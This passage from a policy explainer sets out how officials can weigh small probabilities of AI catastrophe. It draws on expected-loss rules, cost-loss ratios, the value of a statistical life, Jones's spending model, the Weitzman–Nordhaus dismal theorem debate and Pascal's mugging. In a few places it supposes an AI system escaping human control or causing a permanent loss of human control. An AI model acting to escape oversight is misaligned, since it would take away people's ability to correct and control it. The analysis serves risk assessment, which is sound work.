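A model that yields a very small probability raises a further problem, because the chance that the model is wrong may be much larger than the probability itself. Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg have made this argument about estimates of catastrophic risk in general. The overall probability has two parts:

P(catastrophe) = P(model right) × P(catastrophe if right) + P(model wrong) × P(catastrophe if wrong)

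Suppose a company's risk model puts the yearly chance of a catastrophe at one in a million. Reviewers think there is one chance in a thousand that the model contains a serious mistake, and that the yearly chance would be 1% if it did. The possibility of a mistake therefore adds one in 100,000 to the total, ten times the model's estimate. Making the model more precise would hardly change the total, but having a second team check its assumptions might.

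The same correction can lower a high estimate. If a model gives 14%, but there is an even chance that it is wrong and the true figure is 1%, the combined estimate is 7.5%. Doubts about the model can noticeably raise an estimate of one in a million, but they can't noticeably lower it because it is already close to zero.

Narayanan and Kapoor quote the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who writes that uncertainty about whether a model is right often dominates when a risk is improbable but very harmful. They agree, but conclude that anyone who tries to account for this uncertainty ends up guessing, because no model can estimate the chance that it is itself wrong. An adviser can at least report the model's estimate and the allowance for error separately, so that the official can see how much of the total is guesswork.

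### Belief and Plausibility

Lohn calculates two more measures from an expert's three shares, which he calls by their existing mathematical names, Belief and Plausibility. Belief is the strength of the evidence that something will happen. Plausibility is 1 minus the strength of the evidence that it won't. In his die example, a star has a Belief of 1/6 and a Plausibility of 4/6.

The table shows both measures for his two experts who each arrive at 25%. Each triplet lists one expert's shares for certainty in catastrophe, certainty in no catastrophe, and ignorance, in that order.

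| Triplet | Belief | Plausibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| [0.25, 0.75, 0] | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 ÷ (0.25 + 0.75) = 25% |
| [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] | 0.001 | 0.997 | 0.001 ÷ (0.001 + 0.003) = 25% |

The first expert has strong evidence against a catastrophe, so an official can simply weigh a one-in-four chance. The second expert can rule out almost nothing, so the official has good reason to pay for research and to prefer measures that are easy to reverse.

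The triplets may also reveal where two camps disagree. Lohn shows that the sceptics' 0.1% and the concerned group's 25% could rest on the same Belief of 0.0005, with triplets of [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] for the sceptics and [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998] for the concerned group. In that case the two groups would agree on the case for catastrophe and differ over the case against it, so an official should ask the sceptics why they feel safe. Lohn doubts that this describes the real groups, because their arguments suggest that they also differed on the evidence for catastrophe.

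The method has serious weaknesses. Lohn's probability formula leaves out the third number, ignorance. Splitting the one expert's 0.996 of ignorance evenly between the two outcomes would instead give a probability of about 50%. Combining experts' estimates causes further problems. If two independent experts are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe and ignorant about the rest, the standard rules give a joint Belief of 0.32 and a Plausibility of 1. If each is instead certain that the rest means no catastrophe, one rule gives 0.042 for both measures, while another gives a Belief of 0.03 and a Plausibility of 0.32. Lohn admits that the choice of rule can produce strange results.

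A high Plausibility cannot justify action by itself, because someone who knows nothing about a danger must give it a Plausibility of 1. Officials can get most of the benefit without the arithmetic by asking Lohn's two extra questions whenever they are given a probability: how strong is the evidence that this will happen, and how strong is the evidence that it won't?

### Writing the story first and pricing it afterwards

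All these methods assume that someone has thought of the catastrophe in question. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, argue that with advanced AI the greater difficulty is listing what could go wrong. They borrow a solution from American terrorism insurance. A federal programme sends insurers a detailed story about an attack that has never happened, such as a car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium from a named street corner in Atlanta, and insurers must estimate what they would lose. For AI, they propose a repeating procedure:

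1. An agency writes a detailed story of one catastrophe, such as a terrorist using AI to design a nerve agent and releasing it on the New York subway.
2. A separate group of underwriters, the people who price risks for insurers, estimates how likely the event is over a given period and how much damage it would do.
3. The underwriters meanwhile update their estimates for harmful events that have really happened.
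4. The agency combines the estimates for imagined and real events.
5. It publishes the story and the new total.
6. It writes another story and begins again.

Separating writers from underwriters matters because a vivid story can make an event seem likely. Underwriters who did not write the story can accept that it is coherent and still give it a probability close to zero. Carpenter and colleagues therefore expect the procedure to restrain exaggerated fears as well as complacency.

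Their mathematical model shows how much expected loss an analyst would miss by looking only at past events. Suppose the underwriters expect a particular disaster once in 200 years, with losses of $100 billion. The expected loss is $500 million a year. An analyst with only a 20% chance of thinking of the disaster unprompted will, on average, leave out 80% of that, or $400 million a year.

Carpenter and colleagues report no trial of the procedure and no estimate for AI. The insurance precedent is only partial, since insurers in the Atlanta exercise estimate how much they would lose, not how likely the attack is. The model also assumes that the underwriters' errors in estimating losses average out to zero. That may not hold if they share a bias, and nobody can check without a real catastrophe. Still, an official can question the details of a story about a subway attack, which a bare 3% lacks,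 and may notice a step at which the government could stop the attack.

### A template for reporting an estimate

An adviser can put any of these figures before an official in five lines. The example uses the 10% from the institute's 2026 survey.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Event, with any conditions | AI directly causes the deaths of more than 10% of the world's people within five years, assuming that by 2030 it matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. |
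| Period | By 2100: 10%. By 2050: 5%. By 2030: 1%. |
| Source | The median answer of a panel of AI experts in May and June 2026. It rests on their judgment, not on past cases or a tested model. |
| Range | 2% by 2100 if progress is slow. In 2022, with no condition, superforecasters gave 2.13% and AI experts 12%. |
| What would change it | Progress by 2030 that falls short of the rapid scenario, or a smaller AI disaster that leads governments to impose protective rules in time. |

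The first line should also state any assumption the forecasters were told to make about what governments would do. If an adviser cannot fill in a line, that is worth reporting. For example, Lohn describes the event behind the 0.1% and 25% figures as an existential catastrophe in one place and as extinction in another. A permanent loss of human control would be an existential catastrophe but not extinction, so an adviser would have to check the original study before giving either figure to a minister.

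## Working out when a small probability justifies action

An official can have a well-sourced estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe and still not know what to do with it. A 1% chance may justify one measure and not another, depending on what each costs and how much harm it would prevent. For some decisions, the official can safely ignore the risk.

### When the central forecast is enough

Suppose a ministry must set aside money for a bill it cannot predict exactly. It sets aside an amount a, the bill comes to x, and the harm from the mistake is the square of the gap between them. On average, the harm is:

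expected harm = (mean of x − a)² + variance of x

The variance measures how widely x spreads around its mean. No choice of a can change it, so the ministry does best by setting a equal to the mean, which makes the first term zero. It would choose the same amount if it knew that the bill would come to exactly the mean. Economists call this certainty equivalence, and it holds under three conditions:

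- The loss is quadratic. It grows with the square of the error, and setting aside too much does as much harm as setting aside too little.
- The system is linear. Twice the action has twice the effect, and there is no threshold at which things suddenly change.
- The uncertainty is additive. Chance adds something to the outcome, but the decision does not alter how large or how likely that addition is.

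Even then the planner needs the mean, not the median or the mode. If the harm is proportional to the error, and errors in either direction are equally harmful, the median is the best choice. A minister who plans school places on the median forecast is therefore acting sensibly. In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), the Yale economist William Nordhaus uses the term "tail irrelevance" for problems in which the spread of outcomes makes little or no difference to the best policy, and gives certainty equivalence as an example.

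An AI catastrophe violates all three conditions, most clearly the first. Opening a testing institute five years too early wastes five years of its budget, but opening it five years too late may mean missing the chance to prevent millions of deaths. The uncertainty isn't additive either, because safety measures are meant to make the catastrophe less likely.

Damage may not rise in proportion to its cause, so a forecast based on the average can miss a catastrophe. *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025) models an AI system that does no damage while some quantity, such as the computing power used in training, stays below a threshold. Above the threshold, the system jumps to a new state and the damage can be enormous. If the threshold is 10 and the quantity is equally likely to be 6 or 12, the average is 9, which is safe, but the system has a 50% chance of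 crossing the threshold. The paper has no data and does not specify what the quantity would be in practice, so the model illustrates how an average can mislead but is not evidence that AI behaves this way.

### The cost-loss rule

Suppose there is a 97% chance of a loss of 1 and a 3% chance of a loss of 1,000. The median loss is 1, but the mean is 0.97 × 1 + 0.03 × 1,000, or about 31. A measure that reduced the large loss to 1 would have a 3% chance of saving 999, so it would be worth up to about 30. An official who compares medians will find a loss of 1 with or without the measure, and will refuse to pay anything for it.

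To find out whether a measure is worth its price, let C be its cost, L the loss it would prevent and p the probability of that loss. An official who pays for the measure spends C whatever happens. One who doesn't pay loses L with probability p, which comes to p × L on average. Paying is cheaper when:

p × L > C, or p > C / L

C / L is the cost-loss ratio. If a measure costs 10 and would prevent a loss of 1,000, the ratio is 1%, and the measure is worth its cost if the probability of the loss is above 1%. An official and an adviser who disagree about whether the probability is 3% or 10% therefore don't need to resolve their disagreement before acting. They need to resolve it only if one of them thinks the probability is below 1%.

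Few measures against an AI catastrophe would remove the whole risk. If a measure removes only a fraction r of it, the expected loss falls from p × L to p × (1 − r) × L. The saving is p × r × L, so the official should act when:

p × r × L > C

This makes the test harder to pass. If the measure that costs 10 removes only a tenth of the risk, the probability has to be above 10% instead of 1%, and a 3% chance no longer justifies it. The rule also assumes that the government should minimise expected loss, which some critics reject.

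### Applying the rule to the sceptics' own forecast

An adviser can try the rule on a forecast that a sceptical official already accepts. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave a 0.73% chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2050. A catastrophe of that size would kill about 34 million Americans if they died at the same rate as everyone else.

American agencies put a price on those deaths using the value of a statistical life. Shulman and Thornley explain in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that economists estimate this value by asking people how much they would pay for a small reduction in their risk of dying, or by inferring it from the extra wages that dangerous jobs pay and from sales of things like bicycle helmets. If people would each pay $1,000 to cut their risk by one in 10,000, then 10,000 of them would together pay $10 million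 to prevent one expected death.

At $10 million each, 34 million deaths amount to a loss of $340 trillion. A measure that removed 1% of the risk would then be worth:

0.0073 × 0.01 × $340 trillion = about $25 billion

The loss is about 12 times America's yearly output, more than anyone could pay to avoid it. But the measure cuts each American's risk of death by only about seven in a million, which is worth $73 a person, or roughly $3 a year until 2050. People make choices about risks of that size all the time, so the value of a statistical life is a reasonable way to value that reduction.

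The table repeats the calculation for other forecasts from the same tournament, and for a measure that removes only 0.01% of the risk.

| Forecast of a catastrophe | Probability | Value of removing 1% of the risk | Value of removing 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, by 2030 | 0.01% | $0.34 billion | $3.4 million |
| AI experts, by 2030 | 0.35% | $12 billion | $120 million |
| Superforecasters, by 2050 | 0.73% | $25 billion | $250 million |
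| AI experts, by 2050 | 5% | $170 billion | $1.7 billion |

Because the inputs are multiplied together, a tenfold error in any of them changes the answer tenfold. The value of a life has the best evidence behind it. According to Shulman and Thornley, the US Department of Transportation's range for 2021 was about $7 million to $16.5 million, so the choice of value could change the result by a factor of about two. The probability is a judgment, and the two groups' figures for 2050 differ by a factor of seven. The 1% for r is a guess, because nobody has measured how much any policy reduces the chance of an AI catastrophe. It could be 0.01%, or negative if a rule moved development to less careful companies.

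An adviser can work out how large r must be for a programme to break even, instead of defending a particular value. A programme that costs $100 million breaks even on the superforecasters' 2050 figure if it removes one part in 25,000 of the risk. On their 2030 figure, it has to remove one part in 340. The official can then ask the people who would run the programme whether it could plausibly remove that much, and why.

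The $25 billion also depends on whose deaths count and when they happen. American regulators discount future benefits by between 2% and 7% a year, according to Shulman and Thornley. If all the deaths came in 2050, the figure would fall to about $12 billion at a 3% rate and about $5 billion at 7%. A country with a fifth of America's population would count only a fifth of the benefit, even if the measure protected the whole world. The figure would be higher if the calculation included economic damage, smaller disasters and any deaths beyond a tenth of the population.

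### Choosing a date to be ready by

Many decisions about AI are about when to be ready, such as when to open a testing institute. Opening it after powerful AI arrives leaves the country unprotected for a time, while opening it earlier leaves staff and equipment idle until then.

Let each year of being late cost a and each year of being early cost b, and let F be the chance that AI has arrived by the planned opening date. Putting the opening off by a year costs another a if AI has already arrived and saves b if it hasn't. Delay is worthwhile as long as b × (1 − F) is greater than a × F, so the best date is the one at which they are equal:

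F = b / (a + b)

If the two mistakes are equally bad, F is one half and the official should plan on the median. If being a year late is nine times as bad as being a year early, F is one tenth and the official should plan on the 10th percentile. In Ord's forecast the median is 2038, but the 10th percentile is three years away. An institute that takes five years to build would miss that date, so work on it should start now.

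The rule sometimes favors waiting. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, the experts' answers imply roughly a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. An official who accepts that forecast, and thinks opening a year late is four times as bad as opening a year early, should open the new institute in 2039 and can start work in 2034. Acting early might even be the worse mistake for detailed technical rules that would be useless if AI developed in an unexpected way. In that case, the best date falls after the median forecast.

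The cost of a year's delay, a, has to be an expected cost, since AI may arrive and do no harm. If going without the institute for a year adds one chance in 1,000 of a $10 trillion loss, a is $10 billion. The official also has to judge whether the cost builds up year by year. If the whole harm, K, came as soon as AI arrived, it would make no difference whether the institute was one year late or ten. Delaying the opening by a year would then save b if AI didn't arrive that year and cost K if it did, so the institute should open before the yearly chance of arrival rises above b / K. If K is 50 times b, that limit is 2% a year. Ord's one in five chance within five years is about 4% a year, which is already above the limit.

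### Acting now or waiting for a warning

A measure can pass the cost-loss test and still be worth postponing. If a warning is likely to come in time, the official can wait and spend the money only if the danger becomes clear.

Let q be the chance that a timely warning comes if a catastrophe is on its way. An official who waits pays nothing if there is no catastrophe. If there is one, the official pays C when the warning comes and suffers the loss L when it doesn't. Acting now is cheaper than waiting when:

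C < p × (q × C + (1 − q) × L)

Suppose p is 3% and L is 100 times C. With no chance of a warning, waiting costs 3C on average, so the official should act. If q is 0.5, waiting costs 0.03 × (0.5 + 50) × C, or about 1.5C, and acting is still better. If q is 0.8, waiting costs about 0.6C and is the better choice. The two options cost the same when q is about 0.67. Two officials who agree on the cost, the loss and the probability can therefore reach opposite conclusions because one of them trusts warnings more.

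A warning is only timely if it leaves enough time to carry out the measure. The higher forecasts at Grand Forks came too late to save the city, and a five-year institute needs a warning five years ahead. Hadshar reports that the superforecasters who took a follow-up survey put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.225%, but at 1% if AGI arrives by 2070. The arrival of AGI might therefore count as a warning, but it might come too late for any measure that takes years to set up.

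The formula also assumes that the measure costs the same later and that there are no false alarms, meaning warnings followed by no harm. A higher price later makes little difference. With q at 0.8, the measure would have to cost about 17 times as much after a warning before acting now became cheaper. False alarms matter more, because the official pays for the measure each time one occurs. If there is about a 40% chance of a false alarm when no catastrophe is coming, waiting is no better than acting now.

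Economists have also studied whether to delay AI itself. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) cites a 2024 paper by Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, who show that it can be best to adopt a transformative technology later if its harms are irreversible. Irreversible harm is thus a reason to delay the technology while starting protection promptly. Carpenter and colleagues note that the best policy in this model depends on how much damage the technology would do, and question whether anyone can estimate that in advance.

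### How much should a government spend?

Jones, an economist at Stanford, estimates what the United States should spend on reducing the risk that AI kills everyone. Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic, when the risk of death was about 0.3%, though he concedes there is little reason to think 4% was the right amount. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per person.

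In his model, people divide their income between consumption and safety, and spend on safety until they would benefit more from consuming the next dollar. His main case assumes a 1% risk of extinction ten years from now. Spending can remove at most half of this risk, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. The model leaves out the value of future generations. The table shows the best spending in the main case and when one assumption changes.

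| Assumption | Best spending, share of GDP each year |
|---|---|
| Main case | 15.8% |
| The risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| The risk is 0.1% | 0% |
| Money can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| The risk falls due in 20 years | 10.2% |
| One future generation counts too | 29.5% |

Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different inputs, including risks between 0% and 2%. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65% of the runs and zero in a third of them. Jones told Gilson (2026), in an article for Stanford's business school, that he couldn't say exactly what the right number is.

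At the superforecasters' 0.73%, optimal spending in Jones's model is zero. Only a tenth of people die in their catastrophe, so an individual's own risk is about 0.07%. The cost-loss rule justified spending up to $25 billion on the same forecast. The results differ because of r, the share of the risk that the spending removes. In Jones's main case, spending all of American GDP for a year, about $29 trillion, would remove a quarter of the risk. On the same assumptions, $25 billion would remove about 0.03% of it. The cost-loss calculation assumed 1%, which makes the money about 30 times as effective. This may be true of the first few billion dollars, if funders choose the best projects first, but neither Jones's assumption nor the 1% comes from evidence.

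Jones assumes that AI will be developed and asks only how much to spend on making it safer. In an earlier paper, *The AI Dilemma*, he asked how much risk of extinction would be worth taking for growth of 10% a year, and found that fairly large risks could be worth taking if AI also helped people live longer. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs*, a commentary on that paper, adds the option of pausing to work on safety and allows for growth without advanced AI. The author finds that the second change weakens the case for accepting high risks.

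Shulman and Thornley apply ordinary cost-benefit analysis to a package of measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI. They count only catastrophes that kill at least five billion people, and estimate from Ord's figures that the three dangers together have a 1.85% chance of causing one within a decade. The package would cost less than $400 billion over that decade. They assume it would lower the risk by at least 0.1 percentage points and work out the benefit as follows:

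1. Five billion deaths in a population of under nine billion means each American's risk of death falls by about 0.055 percentage points.
2. Among 330 million Americans, that prevents about 181,500 expected deaths.
3. At $7 million each, the low end of the government's range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. Discounted at 7% a year for ten years, the benefit is $646 billion.

The package passes even with this low value of life and high discount rate. About 80% of the benefit goes to Americans alive today, so the argument doesn't depend on people not yet born. This matters to Shulman and Thornley because they think an argument from the vast number of future people would justify enormous sacrifices for tiny reductions in risk, which no democracy would accept.

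Their result is more about the package as a whole than about AI. AI safety and governance account for up to $10 billion of the cost, but the 0.1 points is a judgment about the combined effect of all the measures. To defend that figure, they imagine a large set of worlds that fit the present evidence and suggest that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them. They have a stronger argument for pandemics, which have a historical record that AI lacks. Diseases as bad as Covid-19 come about once a century, and preventing those would be enough to justify the cost.

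An official can still use Shulman and Thornley's method to find the break-even point for the AI part alone. If reducing the risk by 0.1 percentage points is worth $646 billion, a $10 billion programme has to reduce it by about 0.0015 points to break even. Ord's 10% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI over a century comes to about 1% a decade, so the programme would have to remove about 0.15% of the risk. For someone who puts the decade's risk at 0.01%, it would have to remove about 15%, which is a lot to expect from $10 billion. Shulman and Thornley point out that a measure too expensive for the United States alone could still be worth funding for a group of countries that shared the cost.

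### When the worst outcomes dominate the calculation

All these calculations multiply a probability by a loss, on the assumption that the product is finite. The economist Martin Weitzman (2009) argued in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* that it might be infinite for some catastrophes, a result he called the "dismal theorem".

Weitzman's argument starts from the common assumption that an extra dollar is worth more to people who have less. In a standard version, halving someone's consumption makes an extra dollar four times as valuable, and cutting it to 1% makes the dollar 10,000 times as valuable. Weitzman multiplies this value by the probability of each future level of consumption and adds up the results. The total is how much people should give up today for one more unit of consumption in the future.

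If the logarithm of future consumption follows a bell curve whose width is known, the probability of a disaster falls faster with its severity than the value of an extra dollar rises, so the expected value of that dollar is finite. But people have to estimate the width from a limited number of observations. Accounting for that uncertainty gives the curve a fat tail, in which the probabilities of extreme outcomes fall much more slowly. The value of the dollar then rises fast enough to make its expected value infinite, for any finite number of observations.

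Weitzman gets a finite answer by setting a floor below which consumption cannot fall. The floor depends on how much people would pay to avoid the end of civilisation, by analogy with the value of a statistical life. If that amount is 100 times a year's consumption per person, the floor is 1% of today's consumption. If it is 1,000 times, the floor is 0.1%. By the dismal theorem, the total grows without limit as the amount increases. Nobody knows what the amount should be, so an analyst can get almost any answer by changing it.

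Nordhaus (2009), in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, replied that the theorem holds only under limited conditions, which he set out in a 2010 paper. An extra dollar must become infinitely valuable as consumption approaches zero. A society that believed this would spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid, however small the chance of a hit. The tail must also be very fat. Nordhaus looked at economic collapses in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007 and concluded that the tail was too thin for the theorem to apply at normal levels of risk aversion. Those collapses mostly came from wars and swings in commodity prices, so they are weak evidence about AI.

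He also criticises Weitzman for estimating the chance of extreme warming by averaging the 95th percentiles of 22 studies. In his example, one study has 10 observations and another has 10,000. Averaging their 95th percentiles gives a figure about 18 times as high as the one from pooling the data. Anyone who combines several surveys of AI experts could make the same mistake.

Nordhaus's most useful objection for an official is that the theorem doesn't account for what policy can change. An expected loss can be infinite without affecting a decision, if nothing the government does would change the worst outcomes. He still thinks analysts should pay careful attention to tails, and he lists "robotic enslavement" among the events that might deserve it.

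Weitzman had already argued in his original paper that capping the loss does not solve the problem, because the answer then depends on where the analyst puts the cap. He responded to the criticism in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (Weitzman 2009). He and Nordhaus continued the debate in a 2011 symposium, which also included an article by Robert Pindyck, an economist who has studied the value of averting catastrophes. By then, Weitzman was more committed to the basic ideas behind his approach than to its details (Weitzman 2011).

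Nordhaus describes a test that an official can use without settling this debate. Suppose a city decides how far buildings must be from a fault line by considering only earthquakes with at least a 1% chance of happening each year. It can repeat the analysis with cut-offs of 0.1%, 0.01% and so on. If the best distance soon stops changing, the city can ignore anything rarer, but if it keeps growing, the choice of policy depends on the rarest earthquakes.

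The tournament's forecasts allow a similar test for AI. The $25 billion estimate was for a catastrophe that kills exactly a tenth of Americans. The superforecasters also gave a 0.03% chance of extinction by 2050, and counting every American death in that case raises the measure's value to about $34 billion. An official deciding whether to spend $1 billion would reach the same decision either way. For the AI experts, who put extinction at 1.1%, the value triples from $170 billion to about $510 billion. Including extinction makes a much larger difference under the experts' forecast, so an official who accepts it needs to know whether the measure would reduce the risk of extinction at all. The higher values hold only if the measure removes 1% of that risk too. A measure that stops terrorists from misusing AI but does nothing about loss of control might remove much less.

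## Arguments against departing from the central estimate, and the replies

An official can understand an expected-loss calculation and still refuse to act on it. Some critics distrust any argument that multiplies a small probability by a huge loss. Others accept the multiplication but think the proposed measures would do more harm than good, or that a government has no right to impose them. The strength of most of these objections depends on the measure.

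### Tiny probabilities and enormous stakes

In *Pascal's mugging*, Bostrom (2009) imagines an unarmed mugger who tries to talk a man called Pascal out of his wallet. The wallet holds 10 livres, which are worth one happy day to Pascal. The mugger claims magical powers and promises 1,000 quadrillion happy days in return. Pascal thinks there is one chance in 10 quadrillion that the mugger will deliver, so the expected return is 100 happy days, and he hands over the wallet. If Pascal had been more doubtful, the mugger could have offset this by promising more.

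Some warnings about AI rely on a principle that philosophers call fanaticism. *In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2020) defines it as the claim that, for any probability ε above zero and any certain gain v, there is some gain V so large that a chance ε of V is better than v for certain. Most people find this absurd. A minister who suspects that a warning relies on it is right to be wary, because anyone who counts all the people who might ever live can make the stakes as large as the argument requires.

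The usual reply is that 1% is not a tiny probability. It is 100 trillion times Pascal's, and governments act on probabilities much smaller than 1%. The Netherlands, for example, long required the sea defences of its most populous coast to withstand a storm expected once in 10,000 years. The case for acting also doesn't depend on astronomical stakes, since the earlier $25 billion estimate counted only American deaths before 2050.

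Some philosophers would answer Pascal's mugging by ignoring any probability below a threshold. Wilkinson names Bradley Monton as a recent defender of this approach and the 18th-century naturalist Buffon as an early one. Buffon set the threshold at one in 10,000, roughly the chance that a healthy man of 56 would die within a day. The superforecasters' 0.73% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 is more than 70 times as high, and their 0.01% for 2030 equals it. But whether the risk falls below the threshold depends on the period an official considers. Spread evenly over 25 years, 0.73% is about 0.0006% a week, so an official who assessed the risk one week at a time could always ignore it.

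*A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2021) shows why rejecting fanaticism altogether is harder than it looks. Suppose someone is certain of one more good year of life and can swap it for a 99.9% chance of ten years. Most people would accept this swap. Each further swap multiplies the years by ten and the chance of getting them by 0.999. Every swap looks attractive, but after 10,000 of them the chance of getting anything is about one in 22,000. A theory of choice must either recommend the final gamble, reject a swap that offers an enormous gain for a tiny extra risk, or deny that A is better than C whenever A is better than B and B is better than C.

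One way to stop the mugger is to let each extra good life count for less when there have already been many. Wilkinson adds the objection, developed from the philosopher Derek Parfit, that the right choice today could then depend on how well people lived in ancient Egypt. Other philosophers have attacked this argument, and Wilkinson defends it in *Egyptology and Fanaticism*. An official can decide what to do about a 1% risk without settling this dispute.

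Critics argue more persuasively that the relevant probability is the change that a single measure makes. A programme that removes one ten-thousandth of the 0.73% risk estimated by superforecasters has about one chance in 1.4 million of preventing the catastrophe. *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* illustrates the objection with a stranger in a pub who asks for a pint and appeals to the minute chance that an everyday action will affect humanity's future. The EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging* replies that such cases are much like voting, where a single vote almost never decides an election, yet few people think voters are being tricked.

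The comparison with voting is only partly reassuring, because all the votes together decide the election, but nobody has shown that all the safety measures together would prevent a catastrophe. An official can therefore fairly ask what the whole programme would achieve and how anyone knows.

### Why this risk and not an alien invasion

Narayanan and Kapoor observe in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments don't worry much about alien invasions. If they announced an 80% chance that aliens would land within ten years, nobody would act before seeing their evidence. People can imagine any number of disasters, and a government can't pay for protection against all of them. If 40 groups each showed that their cause justified spending $25 billion, the total would be $1 trillion.

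Omaar (2023), an analyst at the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology policy think tank, offered US senators a comparison with the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva. Some people feared that the collider would create a black hole that could destroy the Earth, and physicists published papers that encouraged the idea. That did not happen, and Omaar thinks stopping the research would have been a mistake.

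The physicists, however, had a reassurance that AI developers lack. Cosmic rays have been hitting the Earth and the other planets for billions of years, some with far more energy than the collider produces, and the planets are still here. Nobody can point to a similar record for AI systems more capable than people. The alien comparison also fails, because nobody has seen a spaceship on its way, whereas several companies are openly trying to build such systems.

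Omaar conceded that policymakers can't tell which experts are right, but rather than conclude that the senators should ignore the risk, she proposed an institute modelled on the search for extraterrestrial intelligence. It would agree on a definition of artificial general intelligence, develop tests for it and prepare a plan in case someone builds it. Watching for dangerous AI costs little compared with defending against it, just as searching for aliens costs little compared with defending against them.

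A related objection is that attention to catastrophe takes attention away from harms that AI is already causing. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) recommends that policymakers and researchers give most of their time to more urgent problems. It repeats a remark, attributed to the AI researcher Andrew Ng, that likens concern about existential risk to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Part of the argument was that AI agents were nowhere near doing AI research, even at the level of an ordinary technician. METR's later results on long software tasks suggest that this assessment is out of date.

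Money and ministerial time are scarce, which is a reason to rank risks but not to drop every risk that probably won't happen. An official can rank programmes by the expected loss prevented per dollar, which is p × r × L / C in the cost-loss rule. For example, a $100 million AI programme that prevents $250 million of expected loss returns $2.50 per dollar. If a pandemic programme returns $10 per dollar, it should get the money first, and the AI programme should get nothing if none is left. An advocate therefore can't answer this objection just by showing that a measure is worth more than it costs.

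### What caution can cost

Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar at Harvard, argues in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that a strong precautionary principle, which forbids an activity until someone shows that it is safe, gives no guidance because banning an activity can also be dangerous. A regulator who applied the principle consistently could neither allow advanced AI, which might cause a catastrophe, nor ban it, because a ban might delay a cure for cancer. Sunstein thinks people miss this problem because they look at only one of the dangers.

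An expected-loss calculation avoids paralysis by weighing the dangers of both action and inaction. But anyone who proposes a restriction then has to count the harm it might do. Critics of AI restrictions point to delayed benefits, a lost lead over China and weaker defences.

#### Delayed benefits

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, to risky surgery for a fatal illness. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might cure the diseases and reverse the ageing that kill most of them. He assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average. If everyone kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. Launching superintelligence with a probability x of killing everyone then raises life expectancy if:

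(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, or x < 97%

The limit depends heavily on how much longer people would live. If success added only 20 years, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%.

This compares launching now with never launching. Bostrom also considers waiting while researchers make the system safer, and finds that the best delay is usually between a few months and a few years. In many of his scenarios, developers should move quickly until they have the system and then pause briefly before releasing it widely, because they can learn most by testing the system itself. Where tests can reveal how dangerous a system is, he recommends basing the launch date on the results.

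Bostrom's assumptions probably overstate the harm of a short delay. In his basic models, everyone has a constant one in 40 chance of dying each year. With an initial extinction risk of 10%, a year's delay would be worthwhile only if it cut the risk below about 7.8%. But 170,000 people die each day, or about 0.8% of the world's population a year, which is a third of the rate in the model. At the actual rate, cutting the risk to 9.4% would be enough.

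Bostrom's calculation also counts only people who are already alive. When he posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* online, he warned that an overall judgment would have to include important factors the paper leaves out. In *Full speed ahead*, the commentator Häggström calls the acceleration that Bostrom's paper supports abhorrent in present circumstances. The surgery comparison is weakest on consent, because a patient accepts the risk only for themselves. Bostrom acknowledges that the old and the ill have more to gain from an early launch than the young and healthy.

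For an official, the argument counts against a long ban but not against a testing institute that delays nothing. It even supports having one, since a short pause is useful only if somebody can run the tests and act on a bad result. *Radical Optionality* argues that a government needs years to build this capacity and so can't wait until the technology exists to start building it.

#### A lost lead over China

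The race argument claims that if a government slows its own companies, a Chinese competitor may overtake them, and that the world will be more dangerous if this happens. Both claims are about what might happen, so an official who accepts the argument is already looking beyond the central forecast and should be willing to put numbers on both claims.

Suppose American companies would cause a catastrophe with a probability of 1%, and that a testing rule would cut this to 0.6%. A less careful rival would cause one with a probability of 3%. If the rule raises the chance that the rival gets there first by s, the total risk under the rule is:

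0.6% × (1 − s) + 3% × s

This is below 1% as long as s is less than one in six. A rule that delays each release by a few weeks might meet this condition, but a ten-year ban that only one country observes almost certainly wouldn't. The calculation leaves out the military and political harm of losing the lead, and including it would lower the limit on s. If the rival is no more careless than the American companies, the rule reduces the risk of catastrophe whatever the value of s.

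Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that competition will lead governments to neglect safety. In the Knight Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that accidents mainly harm the country that allows them. They contrast nuclear weapons, which led to an arms race, with nuclear power, which did not because each country suffered from its own lax standards. They exclude military AI and attacks on other countries from this argument. The argument would also fail for an AI system that escaped human control, since the damage wouldn't be confined to one country.

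#### Weaker defences

The same essay contains the most developed case that restrictions could backfire. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread through society gradually, as electricity did, and to stay under human control. They oppose what they call nonproliferation, meaning policies that limit how many people can obtain powerful AI, such as requiring licences to build it or banning open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. They prefer resilience, a society's ability to absorb a shock and recover.

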